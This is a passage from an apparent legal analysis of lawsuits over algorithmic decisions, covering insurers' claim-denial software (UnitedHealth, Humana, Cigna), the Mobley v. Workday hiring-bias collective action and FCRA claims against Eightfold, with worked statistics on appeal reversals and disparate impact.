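Suppose a plan has one million members, and each would have insisted on paying $2 a month less. The overpayment comes to $24 million a year, and the plaintiffs don't have to show which denials the software affected. But every member gets $24 for each year, so the family of someone like Lokken would get no more than a member who never made a claim. The overpayment may also be hard to calculate, since many Medicare Advantage plans charge nothing beyond the standard Medicare premium.

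UnitedHealth responded in August 2026 by asking to add a new defence, more than a year after the deadline for such changes (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026). The defence relies on the *filed-rate doctrine*, under which courts generally won't award damages that amount to second-guessing a price filed with a regulator. Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids, together with the figures they use to set premiums, to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare.

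The patients objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026), arguing that they had complained of overpaying since 2023 and that UnitedHealth had listed 23 other defences in March 2025 but not this one. UnitedHealth said it hadn't understood the damages theory well enough to respond sooner. On September 1, after a 41-minute hearing, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins let the company add the defence. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) records the decision and states that no written order will follow.

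Elkins decided only that UnitedHealth may raise the defence. Its success could depend on what the company told CMS. The patients cite an earlier case against another insurer, Illinois Farmers, in which Tunheim held that the doctrine didn't protect a practice that insurer had not disclosed to its regulator. If UnitedHealth's bids never mentioned nH Predict, the patients have a good answer to the defence in that ruling. If the defence succeeds anyway, they will have to rely on their other measure of damages, which probably means examining each patient's losses.

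The dispute has also affected the timetable. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until December 31, 2026 to ask for class certification and set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027. Elkins has since moved the patients' deadline for expert reports from September 14 to October 14 and told both sides to propose other new dates, so the certification deadline may have moved too.

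### Humana

Humana patients filed *Barrows v. Humana* in Kentucky in December 2023. In *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they accuse the company of using AI "in place of real doctors" without telling its members. In the *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, the judge let four of their eight claims proceed, a better result than the UnitedHealth patients got. The four were breach of contract, breach of good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud. She dismissed the others, three of which the patients had already conceded.

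Humana argued that its evidence of coverage was not a contract. The document itself describes its terms as "part of our contract with you", and the judge held the company to that. She followed Tunheim's reasoning on the contract claims but disagreed with him about unjust enrichment, because these patients were asking about premiums they had paid for a service they didn't get. She could decide that from the contract, without working out which medical bills Humana owed. (One sentence of her opinion calls the claim preempted, but both her reasoning and the final order let it proceed.)

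The two judges also disagreed about which claims had to go through Medicare's appeals before a lawsuit. Tunheim treated a complaint about how a denial was made as a complaint about the denial itself. The Kentucky judge held that most of the claims before her concerned what members had paid for, so the plaintiffs didn't have to finish the appeals first. She would have excused them anyway, partly because of the allegations about Sharon Merkley. According to the complaint, Merkley received seven denials for the same care within 30 days, each after she had won an appeal, and five more after a later hospital stay.

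The difference could matter a great deal to other patients, because a court that follows the Kentucky judge can let a contract claim proceed without finding a reason to excuse the patient from the appeals. Tunheim's approach requires such a reason, and the Kentucky judge noted that the Supreme Court has sharply limited these exceptions. Neither ruling binds judges elsewhere.

Her approach also makes the class very large, because the contract claims cover everyone who bought a Humana Medicare Advantage plan, including people who never asked for post-acute care. Humana argues that a nationwide class of millions is incompatible with Rule 23.

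Both sides are now gathering evidence for that argument. In the *Joint Status Report* (2026), Humana listed the named plaintiffs and some of their relatives among the people it wanted to question under oath, and said it might add former NaviHealth employees. Those employees could describe what happened to reviewers who departed from a forecast. The Kentucky court's July 2026 scheduling order gave the patients until October 15 to request class certification and Humana until January 13, 2027 to respond. The patients can reply as late as April, so a decision before spring 2027 is unlikely. They have also agreed to let Humana add another defence, which the order doesn't identify.

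### Cigna and the plaintiffs who lost their place

The Cigna suit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in California in July 2023. Georgetown Law, which tracks health litigation, lists its original claims as breach of good faith, unjust enrichment, interference with contracts and violation of the state's unfair competition law. The federal rules here differ from those in the Medicare cases because many working Americans get health insurance through an employer, and the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most of those plans. ERISA generally displaces state-law claims over denied benefits and offers narrower remedies, mainly the benefits themselves and orders to follow the plan. The plan's documents can also set a deadline for suing.

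The patients rewrote their complaint three times, and by June 2024 they had six named plaintiffs. Cigna argued in its *Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support* (2024) that three of them lacked standing and that a fourth, Randall Rentsch, had sued too late. It also supplied a sworn statement from one of its doctors, Julie Kessel. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd found that some claims were too late, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. He also agreed that Christina Thornhill, Amanda Bredlow and Suzanne Kisting-Leung, whose name the case still carries, lacked standing to sue over PxDx.

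Cigna succeeded here partly because it brought evidence. UnitedHealth and Humana challenged only the complaints themselves, so the judges had to assume the patients' allegations were true. If a defendant instead disputes the facts behind a plaintiff's right to sue, the judge may weigh evidence from outside the complaint. That gives an insurer with good records a large advantage, because patients have to name people whose claims went through the software before seeing the files that would identify those people.

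Cigna's objection is still sound. PxDx did not harm someone whose claim it never handled, however carelessly Cigna used it on others. The ruling may also eventually help the patients. If Cigna can show that PxDx did not handle three particular claims, it can presumably list the claims that PxDx did handle, and the patients need such a list to define a class.

A fourth plaintiff has since left. The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), which the two sides filed on August 12, removes only Abbas and leaves the class claims as they were. The case therefore continues despite the "order of dismissal" that Georgetown Law lists on August 13. Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remain as plaintiffs, and on August 24 they and Cigna were asking for more time.

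That request, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), would give the patients until October 29 to file their certification brief and Cigna until January 11, 2027 to oppose it. Georgetown Law's list of major filings ends at August 13, so it doesn't show whether the patients filed the brief. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by then.

Much of that evidence will also be used in *Snyder v. Cigna*, a class action over PxDx filed in Connecticut federal court in November 2023. Lawyers in the two cases agreed to use the same search terms, search the same employees' files and question each Cigna witness only once. Sharing the work makes both suits cheaper, but the two courts could still reach different conclusions from the same documents about whether patients' claims over PxDx have enough in common to proceed as a class action.

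### What a 90% reversal rate measures

News stories about these suits often repeat that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time, a figure that comes from the patients' complaints. In *Lokken*, the patients allege that over 90% of denied claims and over 80% of refusals to authorise care in advance are reversed on appeal. JD Supra, a legal news site, quotes similar figures from the Humana complaint: 90% of appeals succeed, and only about 0.2% of members appeal.

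Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, 20 patients appeal and 18 win, a reversal rate of 90%. If the appeals were all decided correctly, 18 denials were wrong, two were right, and the other 9,980 are unknown. The error rate for all denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, which could make it too low.

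The Cigna patients also cite the 0.2% appeal rate, as InsuranceNewsNet reports in *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. Three companies with different customers are unlikely to have the same appeal rate, and the figure's origin in a study of Affordable Care Act plans explains the match. Better data are available for Medicare Advantage. Potter reports that insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

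On those figures, appeals overturned roughly one in ten of all denials. That is a much more useful minimum than 0.18%, although it covers every kind of care and isn't specific to software. If most Medicare Advantage appeals succeed, the alleged 90% reversal rate for nH Predict patients doesn't show that the program was worse than the reviewers at other insurers.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. A patient may send new medical records, or may get worse between the denial and the appeal. The patients themselves allege that UnitedHealth and Humana pay some late-stage claims just to avoid a ruling, and those reversals would reflect the insurer's tactics as well as the merits. A single patient with a string of denials and successful appeals, like Merkley, can also add many reversals to the count.

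The reversal rate is better evidence of what the insurers knew than of how often they wrongly denied claims, and the *Lokken* patients use it that way. A company that loses nine appeals out of ten has good reason to check the denials that nobody appealed. To measure the error rate, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of all denials, using the records the insurer had at the time. Comparing the results with a similar sample from before the insurer adopted the software would help show whether the software had increased the error rate.

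### Finding the denials that the software affected

Patients have tried asking whether nH Predict was involved. Those suing Humana allege that employees refused to give them their reports. Patients won't necessarily find out through an appeal either, because the reviewer has to decide whether the patient qualifies for care and can do that without learning how the insurer reached its decision. Even a file that mentions the forecast, as Walter's did, may not show whether the forecast changed the decision.

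With enough files, the patients could compare the date each person's coverage ended with the date nH Predict had given. A close match across thousands of people would suggest that reviewers followed the program, but accurate forecasts could also explain it, because independent physicians would tend to stop coverage at about the time patients were ready to leave. The most useful files are those of patients who recovered much more slowly than the program predicted. If their coverage usually ended on the predicted date anyway, UnitedHealth and Humana would have trouble arguing that physicians had considered each case.

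For PxDx, the time a doctor spent on each claim would be a better guide, because one second is too short to read a medical record. Cigna could answer that some mismatches between a procedure and a diagnosis are obvious without the record, and for some claims that may be true. The patients would then have to show that PxDx also flagged claims where the record mattered.

They will also need a reliable way to find everyone affected. In March 2026 another judge in the Minnesota court, Jerry Blackwell, refused to certify a class of patients who were suing a UnitedHealth unit over coverage for HIV prevention. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026) reports that the patients' expert had inferred from claims data why doctors ordered certain tests, a method Blackwell did not consider rigorous enough. No algorithm was at issue, but patients who had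 to guess from billing data which denials involved nH Predict would face the same objection. They would have a much stronger case if NaviHealth had kept each forecast with the patient's name, the date and the reviewer who saw it.

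## Hiring suits: whether one algorithm gives everyone the same case

Job applicants who suspect that software rejected them usually have even less information than the patients suing their insurers. An employer can reject someone with a form email or simply not reply. Many applicants never learn that an employer used AI, which Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives as one reason there have been so few suits.

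The main test is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California against a maker of hiring software that thousands of employers use. The plaintiffs argue that applicants to hundreds of employers have the same case because Workday's software assessed them all. Judge Rita Lin provisionally accepted that argument in 2025. Workday has asked her to reverse that decision, and she will hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

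### From Wal-Mart's managers to a shared score

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women who had worked for Wal-Mart tried to sue together over pay and promotion. The company left most of those decisions to local managers. The women had statistics showing that men did better, but the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they did not have a common question. One manager might have discriminated while another did not, so the court could learn little about one woman's case from the reason another missed a promotion. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a class needs common answers, and that raising the same question is not enough.

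The opinion also contains an exception that helps people who sue over software. Quoting a 1982 case, the Court accepted that if an employer used a "biased testing procedure", everyone the test might have hurt would meet two of the conditions for a class action, commonality and typicality. Wal-Mart had no such test. An employer that uses one scores every applicant by the same standard, so a court can decide once whether the test disadvantages women or older people. A program that scores résumés works in much the same way, and it leaves far less room for individual discretion than a system in which thousands of managers make the decisions.

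Even under the exception, a class that wants money must show that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones. The exception also assumes that everyone took the same test. And a hiring program often sends its score to a recruiter, who may follow it, overrule it or never look at it. *Mobley* therefore resembles both situations in *Dukes*, because many applicants went through the same software, but recruiters at hundreds of companies then made their own choices.

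### One vendor acting for many employers

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. Some rejections came within an hour of his application or outside business hours. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than suing each employer separately, which put all the rejections into one case. But he then had to argue that the federal discrimination laws applied to Workday, because they cover employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday was not itself hiring for any of these jobs.

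Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 and let him rewrite it. That July she decided that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates for employers. But, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, she found it plausible that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates. By contrast, she said, a company that makes a spreadsheet isn't responsible if an employer uses it to sort applicants by age and ignores everyone above a cutoff. The complaint alleged that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

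Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims and kept the disparate impact claims. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she relied on the number and timing of the rejections and on the allegation that Workday had trained its AI on biased data.

The agent theory puts responsibility on the company that can change the software for everyone. But it also gives Workday an argument against a class. If some employers let the software reject people and others barely looked at its scores, Workday might have been an agent only for the first group.

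### What the May 2025 certification allowed

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley and four other plaintiffs notify people aged 40 and over who might want to join a collective action for age discrimination. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to clear only a "low bar". At this first stage, Lin had not found that the software discriminated, or even that the applicants' cases were alike, and she can still break up the group after discovery.

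Workday had called the applicants "dissimilar in virtually all the ways that matter", according to Mealey's *Workday Says AI-Hiring Suit Inappropriate For Collective Action* (2025). The order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California answers its objections one at a time:

| Workday's objection | Lin's answer |
|---|---|
| Discovery had begun, so Mobley should have to offer more than allegations. | A standard that rose as discovery went on would reward companies for holding evidence back. |
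| Workday recommends nobody, so the group has no members. | A "low" score for how well someone's skills match a job could count as a denied recommendation, even if the software cannot reject anyone by itself. |
| Employers choose whether to turn the AI features on. | The group includes only people whom those features scored, sorted, ranked or screened. |
| The effects differ between employers. | Statistics can show a net effect across all of them, even if some show none. |
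| Employers' own preferences may explain any disparity. | How far they do is itself a shared question, and Workday can return to it after discovery. |
| The applicants' qualifications differed, and some got interviews or offers. | Plaintiffs need not prove qualifications to make an initial case of disparate impact, though qualifications may affect damages. |
| Only people with many applications and no success belong in the group. | Members need only have faced the same practice. |
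| Workday cannot look up the members or their ages. | It can see which customers enabled AI and, with their consent, retrieve scores. Graduation years can often stand in for age. |
| A notice could reach hundreds of millions of people. | Allegedly harming a great many people is no reason to leave them uninformed. |

Lin's answer about differences between employers matters most and is the easiest to attack. Lin relied on a case against Costco in which a court used nationwide promotion figures even though some regions showed no sign of discrimination. But Costco was one employer that set its promotion practices centrally, while Workday's customers have no common management and each decides how to use the tools.

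The plaintiffs' account of how the bias arises makes it harder for them to show that the software treats applicants uniformly. They allege that Workday trains its AI on each employer's existing workforce, so that it learns to prefer people who resemble current staff. If so, the same product could penalise older applicants when trained at a company full of recent graduates but not when trained at a hospital with many experienced nurses. Workday disputes the allegation, but if Workday is right, its software would be more uniform across employers, which is what the plaintiffs need for a class.

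*EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), from Seyfarth, a law firm that defends employers, criticizes the court for mostly referring to an "AI recommendation system" without defining it. The criticism is reasonable, because whether everyone faced the same system depends on what the system includes. In July 2025, Lin widened the system at issue to include the AI features of HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. Workday objected that HiredScore was separate and used different algorithms, and she again postponed deciding the point.

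Lin then had to decide how people could join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025) set out three stages. First, applicants would fill in an online form listing the employers they had applied to through Workday. An outside administrator would then compare those names with a list of employers that had used the AI features, and anyone with a match could join. Finally, the two sides would ask the employers what result the software had produced for each person. Those who had joined could still be removed at this stage, and the plaintiffs would have to prove that Workday's AI had not recommended the people in the group.

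The plaintiffs paid for the notice, which went out on social media rather than on Workday's platform. More than 15,000 people have joined. Workday had estimated that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. Even if only 15 million people were eligible, 99.9% of them would not have joined. A collective action of this size exposes Workday to far smaller damages than a class action would.

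### The lawyers and the claims in 2026

Lin must also decide whether Mobley's lawyers are fit to represent a class. In January 2026, she told them the evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel", as Elletson (2026) reported in *Judge Questions If Workers' Attys Can Handle AI Bias Class*. They denied causing unreasonable delays. A week later they said other lawyers, including those at the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of the retirees' group AARP, were in "serious discussions" about joining them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026).

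Workday meanwhile attacked the age claim itself. It argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts agree with it. Lin rejected the argument on March 6. HR Dive (2026) reports that she found the long-standing contrary view of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, persuasive even though judges no longer have to defer to it. (The federal government has since retreated from disparate-impact enforcement, but its retreat doesn't repeal the laws that private plaintiffs use.)

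In the same ruling, Lin dismissed some claims under California law and the disability claim of a plaintiff who had survived cancer and had asthma, but she allowed the plaintiffs to try again. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, predicted that Workday's win on the California claims would not last, because the plaintiffs would add the missing facts. The plaintiffs then added that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and on June 22 Lin let the California claims proceed.

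Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under California law an employer's agent can be liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is liable. That could make a class easier to certify, since the plaintiffs may not have to prove a case against each employer first. Judge Lin also held that the state's law properly applied to work done in California, even if the applicant lived elsewhere.

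Bussing had doubted that screening software could tell that someone had cancer or asthma. The plaintiffs answered that software can pick up indirect signs, such as medical leave or gaps in employment, and Lin let that claim go forward in June as well, though it has not yet been tested against evidence. She dismissed a new claim about bias against Asian Americans and struck a theory that Workday had discriminated in hiring its own staff, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add either one.

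In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question about applicants' age claims. She decided that an early appeal would not "materially advance" the end of the case, as quoted in Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The two sides are therefore spending heavily on an age claim that a higher court may later reject. If it does, the plaintiffs could still pursue their California claims, some of which also concern age.

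### Calculating a disparate impact

Suppose a screening tool assesses 1,000 applicants aged 40 or over and 1,000 younger ones. It passes 300 of the older applicants and 400 of the younger ones to a recruiter. The *selection rates* are 30% and 40%.

Under a rule of thumb adopted in 1978, federal agencies generally treat a group's rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75, which is below 0.8. The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group and does not formally apply to age, but the arithmetic is the same.

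The ratio doesn't show whether the gap could be luck. For that, statisticians ask how large a gap they would expect if age made no difference. Overall, 700 of the 2,000 applicants passed, or 35%. The typical random difference between the two rates, called the *standard error*, would then be:

√[0.35 × 0.65 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)] = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

The actual gap of 10 points is about 4.7 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that big less than once in 100,000 tries. The Supreme Court suggested in 1977 that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations (here, standard errors) is hard to put down to chance, so these applicants would have good statistical evidence.

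Suppose a single small employer had 50 applicants in each age group and passed 15 of the older ones and 20 of the younger ones. The rates and the ratio are the same as before, but the gap is only about one standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. An applicant suing this employer might have no statistical case, even if the tool is biased. Pooling applicants from many employers can reveal a disparity that applicants to any one employer could not prove, which is a strong practical reason for suing the vendor.

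Very large numbers create the opposite problem. If a million people in each group applied and the tool passed 39% of the older ones and 40% of the younger ones, the ratio would be 0.975, well above four fifths, but the gap would still be more than 14 standard errors. About 10,000 fewer older applicants would pass, though each one's chance would be only one percentage point lower than a younger applicant's. Courts have disagreed about whether a disparity that small should count.

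A defendant can still justify a practice that causes a disparity. Under the race and sex discrimination laws, it can argue that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business, and under the age law, that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Matching résumés to a list of skills might be reasonable for hiring surgeons and much less so for warehouse staff, so a class that had proved a common disparity could still be split up because the defence differs from job to job.

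### How the same totals can hide different cases

Pooling works only if the pooled applicants really belong together. The example's totals of 300 and 400 could have come from two employers in at least three ways:

| What happened | Employer | 40 and over who passed | Under 40 who passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same gap at both | A | 150 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.75 |
| | B | 150 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.75 |
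| A gap at one only | A | 100 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.50 |
| | B | 200 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 1.00 |
| No gap at either | A | 150 of 750 | 100 of 500 | 1.00 |
| | B | 150 of 250 | 300 of 500 | 1.00 |

If both employers show the same gap, the applicants have a good argument for a common case. If only employer A shows one, employer B's applicants have lost nothing, and a court that looked only at the totals would give them a claim they don't deserve. Lin's 2025 reasoning would still let all the applicants start as one group, because the net effect is real. After discovery, she could reasonably ask why the group includes employer B's applicants.

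If neither employer shows an age gap, a gap in the combined totals is misleading. Employer A might pass 20% of both older and younger applicants, and employer B 60% of both. Older applicants would still have a lower overall pass rate if a larger share of them applied to employer A. The plaintiffs' expert can avoid this mistake by comparing older and younger people who applied to the same employer, ideally for the same kind of job, before combining the results.

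The two employers could equally be two settings or two versions of the same tool. Suppose an update in 2023 introduced a bias and another in 2025 removed it. People who applied between the updates would have a common case with each other but not with earlier or later applicants. To separate these groups, the plaintiffs need to know which version assessed each application, so a class may depend on whether Workday and its customers kept that part of the decision record.

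A suit against one company over its own use of software avoids some of this. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, which began in Illinois in December 2022, Black homeowners allege that the insurer's fraud-screening software singles out their claims for extra checks, which means more paperwork and longer waits. State Farm handles all the claims, so the case doesn't have to cover hundreds of deployers. But different kinds of damage, such as a burst pipe and a burned roof, may call for different checks regardless of who owns the house, and State Farm may have changed its software over time. In September 2023 the judge dismissed part of the suit and let a claim of disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act proceed. The judge was ruling only on the complaint and did not certify a class.

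### Workday's attempt to break up the group

On September 14, 2026, the *Mobley* plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action as well, which would cover applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. To show the software's reach, they cited a Workday witness's testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting product in 2024, and that employers made more than 27 million offers. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026) gives the figures, drawing on Reuters.

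Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Workday argues that the plaintiffs have combined three features that two companies built and trained on different data. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and each customer turns the features on and adjusts them for itself. The company says the court must therefore decide job by job whether it acted as an employer's agent.

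The point about the three features is strong, but it mainly supports having a separate class for each feature. A tool that finds past applicants for a recruiter can hurt people by leaving them out, while a tool that scores new applications can hurt them by giving them low scores, and evidence of bias in one isn't evidence of bias in the other. These differences don't show that two people scored by the same feature have different cases.

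Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This weakens the inference Lin drew in 2024 from Mobley's many rejections. But it doesn't rule out bias in the software, because employers made about one offer for every 13 applications on the 2024 figures, so rejection is the normal result with or without AI. A better test would compare the gap between older and younger applicants' success rates at employers that used a feature with the gap at employers that didn't.

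That test requires the applicants' ages, and the lack of them may be a serious problem for the plaintiffs. Workday says that the data from discovery contain no ages, that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age at all, and that the expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin has not ruled on these arguments. She had expected graduation years to serve as a substitute. Without ages or something close to them, nobody can calculate even the simple selection rates in the example above. A June 2026 ruling that Workday's own bias tests are privileged, listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, ruled out another possible source of evidence.

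### Finding the people who lost something

Suppose the plaintiffs prove the disparity in the first example. The tool turned away 700 older applicants. If it had passed them at the younger group's rate, it would have turned away 600. The disparity therefore denied 100 people a chance with a recruiter, but no one can tell from the totals which of the 700 they were. Most of the 100 would not have got the job anyway. If one in ten people who pass the screen is hired, the group lost about ten jobs.

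A court could review each applicant's qualifications to find the ten who would have been hired, but that would require hundreds of small hearings. It could instead divide ten jobs' worth of pay among all 700 applicants. The defendant would then pay for roughly the harm it caused, but most of the money would go to people who would not have been hired. *Dukes* makes this approach risky, because in that case the Supreme Court refused to let a court calculate back pay from a sample of cases and apply the result to everyone else.

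An order to change the software raises fewer of these problems. Lin held in 2025 that applicants can seek such an order if the software kept them from competing on an equal footing and they plan to apply through Workday again. They do not have to prove that they would have been hired. She suggested that a trial could first decide liability and whether to order changes, leaving each person's damages for later.

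The requirement of a concrete injury can exclude most of a class from damages, as it did in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). The credit bureau's name-matching software wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The class had 8,185 members, but TransUnion had sent only 1,853 of their credit reports to other businesses in the period at issue. The Supreme Court held that the other 6,332 could not recover damages for the false alerts, because an alert that stayed in TransUnion's files had not caused a concrete injury.

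A hiring score can also go unread. Lin's definition of the collective partly accounts for this by requiring that the software either passed its result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. But an employer can receive a score that no recruiter reads, and Workday could argue that the applicant was not injured in that case. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a judge must remove uninjured people before certifying a class. It took a case on that question in 2025 but then dismissed it.

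The plaintiffs also have to identify who belongs in the class. Patients who sued UMR, the UnitedHealth unit, over HIV prevention failed to do this, Bloomberg Law reported, and a hiring class could fail too. Workday now says there is "no evidence" that its AI assessed the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined the age collective. Such evidence may not exist, or the employers that hold it may not have produced it yet. The plaintiffs have a better starting point than the UMR patients did, because Workday told Lin in 2025 that it could look up an applicant's skills-match score if the employer agreed. But they would still need answers from hundreds of employers, and under Lin's 2025 plan any gaps in those answers count against the plaintiffs.

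## Consumer protection, credit-reporting and housing suits

Two job applicants sued the hiring-software company Eightfold in January 2026. They argue that federal law entitled them to see and correct the reports Eightfold made about them before employers relied on those reports. If they are right, they can win even if the scores were accurate and treated everyone alike, so they don't need data on applicants' ages. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against another hiring-software company, may lose because nobody has that data.

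The plaintiffs' suit concerns what a company told people and which notices it sent, so it avoids the hardest questions in a discrimination case. But it can succeed only if an existing law covers the company and gives a remedy to the people the company scored.

### False statements and missing notices

A company can break the law by making false statements about its software, even if the software works well. The patients suing UnitedHealth rely on a sentence about physicians in their contract. Consumer protection laws can support a similar claim when the false statement isn't in a contract. In 2024 the Texas attorney general used such a law against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' conditions. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied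 wrongdoing but agreed to explain such figures in future.

California's Unfair Competition Law is especially broad. It covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a plaintiff has to prove only one of the three. For example, a lender's conduct could be fraudulent if it advertises that a loan officer reads every application when software rejects most of them, and unlawful if it fails to send the reasons for refusal that federal law requires.

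| Type of practice | What the plaintiff must show | Possible claim against the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | The practice breaks another law. | It sent no reasons for refusal. |
| Unfair | The harm outweighs the benefit, or the practice offends a policy found in legislation. (Courts use several tests.) | It rejected people over old debts that say little about whether they would repay. |
| Fraudulent | The practice is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody meant it to. | Its advertisement promised a loan officer. |

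The "unlawful" claim is usually the easiest to prove because a legislature has already written the rule, while under the "unfair" claim the parties are back to arguing about how good the software is.

Private plaintiffs can get their money back under this law and an order to stop the practice, but they can't get damages. The 2004 rule requires them to have lost money or property, so an applicant who paid the lender a fee can sue, while one who applied for free may not be able to. State officials don't have to show a loss and can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

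### Eightfold and the right to see a report

Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience managing products and projects. In December 2025 she applied for two senior jobs at PayPal through web pages with Eightfold's name in the address, and got no interview. Sruti Bhaumik applied for a responsible AI job at Microsoft and received an automated rejection two days later. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that Eightfold scored them both, though neither has seen a score. One of their lawyers, Jenny Yang, used to chair the EEOC, but the suit does not allege bias, as National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) points out.

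The plaintiffs inferred how the software works from Eightfold's marketing and an engineer's blog post. By their account, the software first compares an applicant's experience with the job description. It then estimates, among other things, how well the applicant's skills fit, which job titles they might hold in future and how likely they are to join a company of that kind. A final model, trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes, combines these estimates into a "Match Score" from 0 to 5.

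The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 covers much more than credit. A *consumer report* can be any communication about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a business expects to use in deciding whether to hire them. It must come from a *consumer reporting agency*, a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, in order to supply such reports to others. If Eightfold is one, the law requires several steps:

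1. The employer tells the applicant in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and gets the applicant's permission.
2. The employer certifies to Eightfold that it has done so and will follow the rules on rejections and discrimination. Eightfold gives the employer a summary of the applicant's rights.
3. Before rejecting anyone because of the report, the employer sends that person a copy and an explanation of their rights.
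4. If the applicant disputes something in the report, Eightfold investigates and corrects any mistakes.

Eightfold would also need reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. Applicants would get part of the decision record without having to sue. They could also ask Eightfold for their files, but the Act doesn't require an agency to disclose "risk scores or predictors" in response. Eightfold could therefore argue that it only has to show them the underlying data, and they would then have to rely on the employer's copy for the score.

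Eightfold denies that it is a consumer reporting agency. It argues that it makes software for employers' internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026) and that it doesn't compile dossiers from outside sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). The plaintiffs answer that Eightfold's privacy policy lists LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow among its sources.

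Eightfold looks a lot like a background-check company if it adds facts about Kistler that it found elsewhere, and more like a tool that PayPal uses on its own files if it only compares her résumé with a job description. The question is harder if all the facts about Kistler come from her résumé but a model trained on other people's careers predicts how she would do. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that collecting data to train such a model could be enough to make its developer a consumer reporting agency. The plaintiffs cite that guidance, but the CFPB withdrew it in May 2025, before the job applications they describe in detail.

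TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should decide whether to regulate these tools. They could write clearer rules, but the court still has to decide whether the broad definition Congress passed in 1970 already covers Eightfold.

### Why statutory damages matter

Applicants would have great trouble proving what a missing notice cost them. For a wilful violation, the FCRA lets them recover *statutory damages* of $100 to $1,000 without proving a financial loss.

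Suppose the tool in the earlier hiring example, which assessed 2,000 applicants, produced consumer reports without the required steps. All 2,000 could claim, including those the tool passed to a recruiter, and the court wouldn't have to work out who had missed out on a job. At one violation each, they could recover between $200,000 and $2 million in total. For a million applicants, the range would be $100 million to $1 billion, which raises the same worry about excessive penalties as the White Castle fingerprint case.

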